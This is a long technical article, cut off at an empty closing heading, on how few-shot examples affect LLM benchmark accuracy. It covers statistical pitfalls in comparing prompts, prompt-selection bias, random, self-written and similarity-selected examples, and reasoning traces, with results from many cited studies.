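Reusing the same questions causes trouble when an analysis counts each answer as new evidence. A December 2025 study, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026), shows how. Models had to say whether a syllogism's conclusion follows from its two premises. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. They gave the resulting 160 items to 14 models at three temperatures (the setting that controls randomness). The few-shot prompt contained four solved examples, and every prompt asked for a one-word answer, "correct" or "incorrect".

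Average accuracy was 82.7% zero-shot and 79.1% few-shot. The 14 models, three temperatures and 160 items make 6,720 pairs of answers. In 786 of them only the zero-shot answer was right, and in 546 only the few-shot answer was. McNemar's statistic is (240 − 1)² / 1,332 = 42.88, far beyond 3.84. Their other tests gave weaker results:

| Test | What it compares | p-value | After Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|
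| McNemar | 6,720 pairs of single answers | below 0.0001 | not given |
| Paired t-test | 42 pairs of average scores | 0.0165 | 0.0495 |
| Wilcoxon | The same 42 pairs, by rank | 0.0195 | 0.0584 |
| Friedman | All four kinds of prompt, by rank | 0.356 | not given |

The Friedman test is broader than the others because it checks whether any of the four kinds of prompt does consistently better or worse than the rest. Two of the four, a one-example prompt and a step-by-step prompt, gave nearly the same results as zero-shot, which makes the few-shot loss harder for this test to detect. The t-test uses the size of each loss, so a few models with large losses can make its result significant, while the Wilcoxon test uses only the order of the sizes. The t-test and Wilcoxon results don't disagree, because their corrected p-values are nearly the same even though they fall on either side of 0.05.

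The McNemar result looks so much stronger because the test treats all 6,720 answers as independent. If an example in the prompt misleads models about one syllogism, it may mislead several models at three temperatures and on four variants of that syllogism, and the test counts each error as separate evidence. Miller measured how much this can matter on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while clustering, which groups the translations of each problem, gave 1.62.

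The t-test has a milder form of the same fault, since its 42 pairs come from only 14 models. If every model had behaved identically at all three temperatures, the t statistic would drop from 2.50 to about 1.4, and chance alone produces a value that large nearly one time in five. The correct value lies somewhere between the two. The four examples did lower the average score of these models on these syllogisms by 3.6 points, but the evidence that they would do so for other models and syllogisms is much weaker than you would conclude from the 42.88.

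A test can also be too strict. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) describes single-run gains of 0.46 to 2.29 points that a paired procedure over three runs did not confirm. The experiments included news and image classification. With three differences, a test that flips their signs has eight possible outcomes and can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, so it would not have confirmed a real gain either.

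### The best of many prompts

If someone tests ten prompts with the same true accuracy and reports the highest score, that score will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, assuming the scores are independent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the corresponding figure as 1.03 for four prompts and 1.77 for sixteen. On GPQA Diamond, where the standard error at 70% accuracy is 3.3 points, the best of ten prompts would appear to gain about five points (1.54 × 3.3) with no real improvement.

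That calculation assumes that the ten scores have independent errors, but all ten prompts are normally tested on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together, so only the error specific to each prompt affects which one wins. We can estimate the size of that error from the GSM8K comparison above. The difference between the two prompts had a standard error of 1.03 points, so the part specific to each prompt is 1.03 / √2 = 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the whole error of one score. The best of ten such prompts would look about 1.1 points better than it is, instead of 1.5. More similar prompts would give a smaller bias.

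The bias grows when people choose a prompt by scoring candidates repeatedly on the same few questions. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

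Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Picking the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions gave figures that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, a weighted mix of all the shortlisted prompts. Some of that gap may be real, because the best prompt could be better than the mix.

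Luck can also distort comparisons between models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that it inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 leaderboards. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, is 0.9 points. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. GSM8K and MATH come with training problems that can be used to choose the prompt. Splitting GPQA Diamond's 198 questions in half would leave 99 for the measurement, with a standard error of 4.6 points at 70% accuracy. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

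## Adding random or fixed examples

The simplest way to choose examples is to ignore the question. An experimenter draws solved problems at random from a training set, or writes a few by hand, and puts them before every question. Pushkin and colleagues point out that developers still use such examples when they report scores for new models. The examples contain nothing specific to the question, so they can help only by showing the model what a solution should look like. A model that already writes out its steps has little to learn from that, and in some experiments the examples made its answers much worse.

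### Random problems from the training set

Pushkin and colleagues measured how much random examples change accuracy on GSM8K for three small models from 2024: Mistral's Mathstral-7B, which specialises in multi-step mathematics; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that does well on reasoning tests; and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another general model.

Each prompt contained 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples, and the scores are again averages over ten random draws. The two zero-shot baselines were the bare question and the question with "Let's think step by step" added to the start of the model's reply.

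| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Dataset examples, best result | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Model's own examples, best result | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Own examples written with the instruction, best result | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Each of the three rows with examples shows the highest score from five different numbers of examples. The dataset row also uses the better of two extraction methods, one with a sentence about the answer format and one without. This favours the examples, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Even so, dataset examples scored below the step-by-step instruction for all three models.

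Mathstral lost the most accuracy. A single dataset example cut its score from 83.8% to about 72%, and adding fifteen more recovered at most two percentage points. Extraction errors can't explain the loss, because the prompt-based score was just as low.

The paper reports inconsistent results for Qwen. According to the text, Qwen never exceeds 83.4% with dataset examples, five points below its accuracy with the question alone. But the full results include 87.6% with four examples, so the smallest loss is one point, about the standard error for a comparison like this. The loss grows to 4.1 points with sixteen examples.

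Llama is the only model that did better with dataset examples than with the question alone, by 13 points. Pushkin and colleagues show why with a problem they chose to highlight the difference between models. Someone adds 10 litres of orange drink, which is two-thirds water, to 15 litres of pineapple drink, which is three-fifths water, but spills a litre of the orange drink first. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres? Mathstral reached the right answer, 15, in six steps. Llama began its reply with "16 liters", calculated a total of 15 along the way, and then went back to 16.

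Examples that put the working before the answer can help a lot when a model would otherwise answer first. But the instruction also gets the model to put its working first, in only one sentence, and it scored 1.1 points higher than the best set of dataset examples. By contrast, when Kojima and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022, eight worked examples scored 8 points higher than the instruction.

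### Examples the model wrote itself

Dataset examples may lower accuracy because people wrote them in a style the model doesn't normally use. To test this, Pushkin and colleagues had each model solve all of the roughly 7,500 training problems, kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and drew random examples from these. In one version, the model was given only the question when it solved the problems, and in the other it was also given the step-by-step instruction.

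Mathstral scored between 81.6% and 83.6% with its own solutions as examples, about ten points higher than with the dataset's solutions. The problems came from the same training set, so most of the gap probably comes from how the solutions were written. But keeping only correct solutions also removes the problems that are hardest for the model, which may explain part of the gap.

Pushkin and colleagues think that an unfamiliar style distracts a model, just as a required format does. When the model already sets out its reasoning well, examples offer no useful guidance to make up for the distraction.

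A model's own examples did little for the two stronger models compared with the matching zero-shot prompt. Mathstral stayed slightly below its zero-shot scores, and Qwen gained at most one point. Llama had the largest gain from random examples in this experiment, rising from 81.4% with the step-by-step instruction to 84.4% with sixteen examples. With one to eight examples, it scored between 81.1% and 82.0%. Building the pool also meant running the model on thousands of problems with known answers, which is a lot of work for three points on a test where newer models score near the maximum.

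In some of the pool's solutions, Llama and Qwen carried on the conversation after solving the problem, and other solutions reached the right number without justifying it. Cutting off the extra text and filtering out solutions with incomplete reasoning raised Llama's score by 0.7 to 2.2 points when its examples came from the bare question. In the other cases, this cleaning changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction.

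These results cover one test and models with 7 or 8 billion weights, none of which writes the long working of a reasoning model.

### DeepSeek's advice

DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning, and its developers advise against giving it examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". The developers recommend describing the problem directly and stating the output format. In their own evaluation, they converted three tests that normally come with examples, including MMLU-Pro, to zero-shot prompts because the worked examples might hurt the model's performance. They kept three examples in the prompts for DROP, a reading test.

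The developers have probably run R1 on more tests than anyone else, so their advice deserves some weight. But they give no figures and don't say which tests they tried or how many examples they used, so we can't tell whether the loss is one point or ten.

*CODE-DITING* (2025) offers some indirect support. It tested how well small distilled versions of R1, which are existing models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, judge code. The plainest prompt worked best for both the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models, and more complex prompts often lowered accuracy. These results concern elaborate prompts in general, so they are only weak evidence about solved examples.

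### An experiment in which examples helped

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, checked DeepSeek's advice and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five distilled R1 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and two reasoning models from other developers. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They gave each model the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", or the question after five fixed examples with short worked solutions.

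Adding five examples gave higher accuracy than the question alone in 33 of the 42 combinations of model and test. With five examples, the accuracy of R1-32B, the largest distilled model, rose from 42.3% to 79.0% on MATH and from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. With the instruction alone, it reached 75.6% on MATH but only 13.3% on AIME. On GSM8K the instruction helped more, adding over nine points to the 82.7% the model scored with the question alone, while five examples added half a point.

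Ge and colleagues then varied the number of examples on AIME 2024 and concluded that one is best. R1-32B's scores were:

| Examples | Accuracy | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 3 |
| 1 | 56.7% | 17 |
| 2 | 40.0% | 12 |
| 3 | 30.0% | 9 |
| 4 | 43.3% | 13 |
| 5 | 43.3% | 13 |

The jump from 3 problems to 17 is far too large to be luck, but the advantage of one example over four or five is much less certain. In the most favourable case, the one-example prompt solved all 13 problems that the five-example prompt did, plus four more. Even then, if the two prompts were equally good, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur by chance one time in eight.

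### Was the baseline sound?

R1-32B's score of 10% on AIME 2024 without examples looks wrong, because DeepSeek reported 72.6% for the same model on the same 30 problems. The other distilled models show similar gaps. The table's last column gives Ge and colleagues' count of phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" per response, averaged over responses to the question alone.

| Model | DeepSeek's score | Question only | Five examples | "Wait" phrases per problem |
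|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 28.9% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 838 |
| R1-7B | 55.5% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 435 |
| R1-8B | 50.4% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 60 |
| R1-14B | 69.7% | 6.7% | 33.0% | 529 |
| R1-32B | 72.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% | 414 |

Given only the question, four of the five models scored at least 25 points below DeepSeek's figure. The fifth, R1-8B, had by far the smallest gap, but adding five examples lowered its score. The examples also lowered its scores on AMC 2023, another school contest, from 62.5% to 50.0%, and on GSM8K from 78.2% to 69.1%. They raised its scores by 2.4 points on MATH and 22 points on a set of SAT questions.

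Two of the experiment's settings are likely causes of the low baselines. One is that Ge and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the models always picked the most likely token. Guo and colleagues had found that reasoning models repeat themselves more at this setting and that their scores vary a lot from one version to the next. Guo and colleagues instead used a temperature of 0.6, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and averaged their AIME scores over 64 answers per problem.

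A response with more than 400 "waits" looks like a model stuck in a loop at temperature zero. This seems a simpler explanation than the one from Ge and colleagues, who read it as overthinking and suggest that training made the models too sensitive to words of self-correction. As evidence, they showed that R1-8B pays more attention to the word "Wait" in a sample sentence than the Llama model it was built from. But R1-8B wrote the fewest such phrases of the five models, so this does little to explain the hundreds in the others.

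The other likely cause is the prompt format. The four models built on Qwen saw the text as "Question:" followed by "Answer:", which looks more like a workbook page than a request to an assistant. R1-8B, built on Llama, saw "User:" and "Assistant:", which are probably closer to the conversations assistants are trained on. Ge and colleagues also found that when the models were given only the question on MATH, many responses had fewer than 30 tokens of working, so the models sometimes skipped the long reasoning they were trained to do.

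Examples would help with both faults, since they show the working before the answer and then stop. But they also seem to have made the models imitate short solutions. With five examples, correct answers on MATH clustered around 100 tokens of working, while the full DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on a set of 2024 contest problems. Those problems are harder than most of MATH, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

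The large gains therefore seem to come mostly from a faulty baseline. Even with its best prompt, which had one example, R1-32B scored 16 points below DeepSeek's published result with no examples. With DeepSeek's settings, the model starts from about 73%, and this experiment doesn't show how an example would change that score. Testing this would take little compute. The same 30 problems could be run many times each, with and without one example, using the recommended sampling and conversation format.

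When a reasoning model has to run at temperature zero or outside its normal format, a solved example may still recover some of the lost accuracy. It may also shorten the response. On one AIME problem that R1-32B solved both with and without examples, adding five examples reduced its reasoning from 1,088 tokens to 420.

### Open models in 2026

The newest models in these experiments are Google's Gemma 4 models, and none of the experiments includes a frontier model. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested three Gemma 4 models, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models. They used three prompts: the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", and a few fixed examples with the same instruction.

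The examples were very easy. For MATH they were 7 + 8, 3 squared, and solving x + 2 = 5. For GSM8K, one asked how many apples Sara has left if she starts with 18 and gives 7 away. Every mathematics prompt, with or without examples, told the model to use at most four short steps and to finish with four hash marks and the answer. This table compares the question alone with the three examples on 500 GSM8K questions and the 238 easier MATH problems (levels 1 to 3):

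| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples | MATH, no examples | MATH, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.0% | 68.4% | 69.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77.2% | 73.8% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 67.4% | 71.8% | 61.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.2% | 76.2% | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 81.2% | 21.8% | 63.9% |

The effect of the examples ranges from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 42 points. The Phi-4 models scored too low for a useful comparison. Phi-4-Reasoning, for instance, scored at most 4.2% on GSM8K because the scoring program found no final answer in more than 95% of its responses.

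These baselines also look too low. Responses could be at most 512 tokens long on GSM8K and 1,024 on MATH, which is tight for models that write out long reasoning. In Verma's experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 93.18% on GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 16 points higher than here. A score of 21.8% on the easier MATH problems is hard to believe for a model that gets 77% on GSM8K.

Response times suggest that the length limit affected the results. The models answered one question at a time, so a longer average time normally means a longer response. On MATH, three examples shortened the average time for four of the five models in the table, and all four became more accurate. For the fifth, Gemma-4-26B, the average time rose from 14 to 24 seconds and accuracy fell by 12 points. This pattern would appear if the examples changed how many responses finished before the limit. The examples may also have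 affected reasoning itself, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, adding examples raised Gemma-4-26B's accuracy from 60.2% to 69.8% and cut the share of unreadable answers from 29.8% to 15.6%. Accuracy among the readable answers was about 86% without examples and 83% with them, so the gain came from more answers being in a readable format.

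Manik and Wang also ran a cleaner comparison, on 500 questions from ARC Challenge with four of the models. The original prompts allowed only a letter as the answer, even when they also told the model to think step by step. A revised version allowed up to four short steps before the letter. These are the average scores of the four models:

| Prompt, with the step-by-step instruction | No examples | Three examples |
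|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 57.9% | 63.8% |
| Short reasoning allowed | 89.3% | 82.3% |

Adding examples raised accuracy by 5.9 points when the models had to answer with only a letter, but the same examples lowered it by 7 points when the models could write a few steps first. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read explain little of that drop, since a second program measured 92.0% accuracy without examples and 85.8% with them. Letting the models reason raised accuracy by 31 points without any examples, several times the gain from adding examples to the letter-only prompt.

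## Adding examples similar to the question

Similarity selection picks the solved problems that most resemble each new question. In 2021 this worked far better for GPT-3 than choosing examples at random. But recent models usually score no higher on mathematics problems with similar examples than with none.

### How similarity selection works

The tester needs a pool of solved problems, such as GSM8K's training set, and an encoder. An encoder is a small model that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The selection then takes four steps:

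1. Run the encoder on every question in the pool and store the vectors.
2. Run it on the new question.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the new vector and each stored one.
4. Put the k problems with the highest similarity, and their solutions, before the new question.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For a question vector q and an example vector e, it is

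> cosine similarity = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

where q · e is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder turns the printer question from the first section into (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The pool contains the leaflet problem, the garden problem and a new one: "One printer prints 12 pages a minute, and each page costs 4 cents. How much do 270 pages cost?" With made-up vectors, the results could look like this:

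| Problem in the pool | Vector | Length | q · e | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of printing | (6, 3, 2) | 7 | 20 | 20 / 21 = 0.95 |
| Leaflets | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 8 / 9 = 0.89 |
| Garden fence | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | 4 | 4 / 9 = 0.44 |

With k = 1, the program picks the cost problem, which has the same printer, speed and number of pages (270) as the question. But solving the cost problem takes one multiplication, while the printer question requires adding two rates, as the leaflet problem does.

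Researchers have proposed many other selection rules:

- BM25, an older search method, compares the words of two texts instead of their meanings and gives rare words more weight.
- Complexity-based selection picks the solved problems with the most steps.
- Vote-K looks for a varied set of examples.
- Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) adds examples one at a time, preferring those close to the question but unlike the ones already chosen.
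- A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set at once, so that the examples suit both the question and each other.
- EXPLORA evaluates whole sets of examples without using the model's own confidence.
- Coverage methods look for examples that together contain everything the question involves. Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara (2026), in *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset*, test a version that picks the closest example, subtracts its contribution from the question's vector, and searches again for whatever is left.
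- LMS3, one of the baselines in *Process In-Context Learning* (2026), balances similarity against the stability of the model's reasoning and can reject examples.

### The early case for it

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, first found that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on which examples it was given. With five random sets of examples, its accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. Then, on 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions test, they found that GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten examples most similar to each question and 31% with the ten least similar.

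On the full test, accuracy rose from 28.6% with random examples to 41.6% with similar ones. It also rose by 9.2 points on Web Questions and 3.2 on TriviaQA, two other sets of factual questions. The choice of encoder mattered too, since one without extra training on sentence comparison gave 57.5% on TriviaQA, slightly worse than random examples (59.2%).

Some retrieved examples nearly contained the answer. One question was which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, are modelled on. The search returned a reworded version of the same question with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 answered correctly with this example in the prompt and incorrectly with random ones. This helps when the task is to recall facts, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning. Reusing the nearest example's answer scored only 24.0% on Natural Questions,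 so GPT-3 was doing more than copying.

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained an encoder to choose examples for each question. For each training question, they took 50 candidate examples and measured how likely a language model was to produce the correct output with each candidate in the prompt. They then trained the encoder to place the question near the candidates that had helped most and away from those that had helped least.

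The tests used tasks that turn a sentence into a formal notation. In MTOP, one of these tasks, "call Zoey's wife" becomes a nested expression in square brackets with labels such as CREATE_CALL. GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, got 7.3% right with random examples, 48.7% with similarity selection and 64.2% with the trained encoder. A model can't infer this notation from the question alone, so an example that used the right labels helped a lot.

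Both papers compared similar examples with random ones, not with a zero-shot prompt. Their results made selecting similar examples a standard technique, and Microsoft researchers later included it in Medprompt, a multi-step prompting method for answering medical questions.

### Seven selection methods on mathematics

Cheng and colleagues used their corrected scoring program to compare few-shot prompts with zero-shot prompts. They gave each model eight examples from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, chosen by one of seven methods: random selection, similarity selection, complexity, Vote-K, DPP, MMR and EXPLORA. For most combinations of model and test, accuracy with examples was about the same as zero-shot or lower, regardless of selection method. LLaMA3.1-8B did slightly better with examples, but on GSM8K the gain was a single question, as described in the section on chance.

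They also varied the number of examples for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, since eight might have been the wrong number. Zero-shot was still the most accurate in most settings. The exceptions were mainly on GSM8K, where complexity-based selection with four or six examples gained about 0.2 points, or about three questions out of 1,319, which is too few to distinguish from chance. On MATH, which is harder and leaves more room for improvement, nearly every selection method scored below zero-shot at every number of examples.

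LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B did gain from examples, but size alone doesn't explain why. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about a fifth as many weights as Qwen-7B, yet it did best without examples, as did LLaMA3.2-3B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned these reasoning patterns in training, while older and very small ones still need examples that show the intermediate steps. This would also explain why papers from 2022 and 2023 found gains from choosing examples carefully.

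### Similar against random examples

In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models, all with fewer than 10 billion weights, on questions about images. The nine tasks include counting objects, judging where things are and putting events in order. For each question, a program retrieved the most similar questions as examples by comparing both images and text. These examples were much closer to the question than random ones.

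Models did no better with four examples similar to the question than with four random ones. Scores were higher with similar examples for 11 of the 26 models and lower for the other 15. The average difference was −0.6 points, with a range of −3.5 to +1.4.

The three models without instruction tuning gained 23 to 44 points from random examples, while the other 23 models gained 0.4 points on average. Qwen2-VL-2B without instruction tuning went from 18.4% to 62.2%. The questions had two to four options, so guessing would give at least 25%. The 18.4% score probably means that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read, and that the examples fixed this.

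Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, studied analogical prompting, in which the model writes its own examples before it answers. They asked GPT-3.5 to write problems relevant to the question, random problems of the same kind, or problems about biology. They tested this on three samples of 500 questions each from GSM8K and MATH, and on five logic and language tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard test.

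| Examples GPT-3.5 wrote | Similarity to the question (GSM8K) | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.54 | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random, same kind of task | 0.30 | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Biology | 0.06 | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant examples gave the highest accuracy only on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, accuracy was almost four points lower with relevant examples than with unrelated questions, such as how photosynthesis works. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and several Llama models were also less accurate on GSM8K with relevant examples than with unrelated ones.

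The likely reason is that relevant problems are harder to write and solve. When Qin and colleagues manually checked 50 examples of each kind for MATH, 62% of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86% of the random mathematics problems. They then replaced the examples' answers with GPT-4's, which were mostly right, and used the corrected examples in a new prompt. Accuracy on MATH rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant examples, and from 39.2% to 40.0% with random ones.

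Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples matters and their relevance does not. Their MATH result is weaker support for the claim about relevance, because relevant examples led by 4.4 points once their answers were correct. A lead of that size on 500 questions could be luck, and there was no such lead on GSM8K. The experiment also had no zero-shot baseline, so it can't show whether any of these examples were better than none.

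### Why similar questions can need different methods

An encoder compares what questions are about, which is only a rough guide to how to solve them. The answer to "In how many ways can five people choose a chair and a secretary?" is 5 × 4 = 20. The answer to "In how many ways can five people choose two delegates?" is 10, because the order doesn't matter. The wording is nearly identical, but a model that imitates the first solution will get the second question wrong. A question about two taps filling a bath, by contrast, needs the same method as the one about the two printers but shares almost no words with it.

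*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of examples for each question, one made of the most similar training problems and the other of the least similar, and averaged the results over five models. The similar set did better on BANKING77, which asks models to sort bank customers' messages into categories. On geometry problems, number theory problems and a set of detective stories, it did worse than both the least similar set and the original set, which was chosen without regard to the question. A similar bank message usually belongs in the same category, but a similar mathematics problem may have a solution that misleads the model, and the model may also copy details from it.

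Examples chosen for similarity can also lack the facts needed to answer the question. Li and colleagues describe a question about whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 had the name of a Second World War battle. Similarity selection returned examples about Apollo missions and the Moon landing. None mentioned the ship, the USS Iwo Jima, so they were no more useful than random facts.

### Where similar examples came out ahead

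The strongest results in favour of choosing examples similar to the question, for reasoning questions, also come from Li and colleagues. They gave five examples to each of eight open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. The figures below are average changes from zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Random examples | Similar examples | Word overlap (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA (algebra word problems) | +3.1 | +7.6 | +7.0 |
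| MathQA (mathematics word problems) | +2.7 | +11.2 | +11.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

Random examples already show the model the answer format, so the extra 4.5 points on AQUA and 8.5 on MathQA must come mostly from the choice of examples. Li and colleagues think the reason is that many questions in these two tests follow the same templates. For a MathQA question about shares bought at a discount, the search returned a near copy with the same combination of shares, discount, dividend and interest rate. The model then only has to put new numbers into a worked solution. Adding similar examples is useful when real questions repeat in this way, as they might at a help desk or tax office, but these results are weak evidence that it helps with unfamiliar problems. The models were small, and some had no instruction tuning.

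GPT-4o-mini also did better on average with similar examples when Krazius and colleagues tested it on six tasks with 200 questions each. For every question, a search program retrieved the five most similar examples from a pool of 100, 200 or 300. The largest pool gave the best average of all the prompts they tried:

| Task | Zero-shot | Five similar examples from a pool of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5% | 66.0% |
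| Spotting logical fallacies | 78.0% | 85.5% |
| Checking facts | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Social situations | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Following directions (Navigate) | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Average | 74.5% | 78.3% |

The average gain of 3.8 points is 46 more correct answers out of 1,200. If the two prompts had run on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. Both prompts ran on the same questions, which probably makes the error smaller, so some of the gain is likely to be real. All of the gain comes from the first three tasks. On BoolQ, where the passage already contains the answer, the examples lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

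Choosing similar examples may matter less here than having examples at all. A fixed set of 200 examples, used for every question, averaged 77.8%, only half a point lower than similar examples. Krazius and colleagues compared the best and second-best prompts on each task that had a single best prompt and found no significant difference. They did not test the best prompt against zero-shot.

None of the six tasks requires hard reasoning. They are short multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The prompts told the model to give only the answer, so the 11.5-point gain in mathematics is a poor guide to normal use, as the section on baselines explained. GPT-4o-mini is also not a reasoning model.

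### Choices for the tester

Anyone who tests similarity selection has to make several decisions, and each can change the result.

A larger pool of examples is more likely to contain a close match to the question. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy with similar examples rose as the pool grew from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, while its accuracy with random examples hardly changed. Krazius and colleagues saw average accuracy rise from 75.8% to 78.3% when the pool grew from 100 to 300. The solutions in the pool should show their steps and be correct, since a wrong solution does more harm when its problem closely resembles the question.

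The number of examples, k, is harder to settle in advance. In the image tests, eight examples were no better than four. Reasoning models can sometimes benefit from far more. Chung and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, but was only about 65% to 66% with 32 and 64. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% with 16 examples and 75.8% with 128. These examples weren't selected for similarity, and the comparison doesn't include a zero-shot score. A tester should choose k using practice questions rather than the test itself.

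The order of the examples matters little when there are only a few and they cover simple facts. GPT-3's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed between 41.6% and 42.8% across five orders. Placing the closest example last was best on that test but slightly worse on the other two. With long worked solutions, the effect is larger and grows with the number of examples, though not in every case. Chung and colleagues arranged 64 geometry examples so that each led smoothly to the next, and GPT-5.2's score rose by 5.4 points, the largest gain they report. With 128 examples, the same method added only 0.2 points. The simplest precaution is to fix one rule for the order, such as closest last, and run a few shuffled versions to see how much the score changes.

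Finally, the test questions must not be in the pool, because the search will then return the question itself with a similarity of 1, and the model can copy the answer. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a paraphrase or a version with one changed number will also rank first. Krazius and colleagues kept their test questions apart from the pool, but separate files can still contain near copies, as the Mughal Gardens question shows. A quick check is to read the 50 pairs of test question and retrieved example with the highest similarity. If many are near copies, the test should be run again without them and both scores reported. The test should also be run with random examples from the same pool, to show how much of the gain comes from choosing similar examples rather than from having any examples.

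## Adding long reasoning traces

In most tests, adding whole reasoning traces to the prompt has made little difference or lowered the score. Extracts and summaries of traces have done better, although some of their gain probably comes from weak baselines. The reason to test traces is that most of the examples in the last two sections were short solutions, which may not help a reasoning model that already writes thousands of tokens on a hard problem. A stronger model's full trace could help more, because it includes the checks, wrong turns and changes of plan that a short solution leaves out.

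### Examples from stronger models

Cheng and colleagues suspected that ordinary examples were too easy for recent models, so they replaced the solutions in the examples with ones from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max. Qwen2.5-Max is an instruction-tuned model stronger than the three Qwen2.5 models they were testing, which had 7, 14 and 72 billion weights. R1's solutions were so long that the researchers put at most four in a prompt.

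On GSM8K and MATH, these examples generally did better than eight ordinary ones but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt. One exception was the 72B model on MATH with six Qwen2.5-Max examples. Ordinary examples had mostly left scores at or below the zero-shot level, so the better examples mainly made up for that loss.

The models also seem to have made little use of the content of the new examples. When Cheng and colleagues scrambled or masked the words, accuracy barely changed in most settings, just as with ordinary examples. The models did not learn to check their own work as R1 does.

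Examples from a stronger model may even be a disadvantage. Chung and colleagues gave models three kinds of examples: the dataset's solutions, a stronger model's solutions, and the tested model's own solutions. The model's own solutions worked best, even when some of them ended in a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B did better with its own solutions than with those of the larger Qwen3-14B. The advantage of using a model's own solutions shrank as models got stronger. The result fits the view of Pushkin and colleagues that an unfamiliar style distracts a model.

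### Retrieved traces and reasoning models

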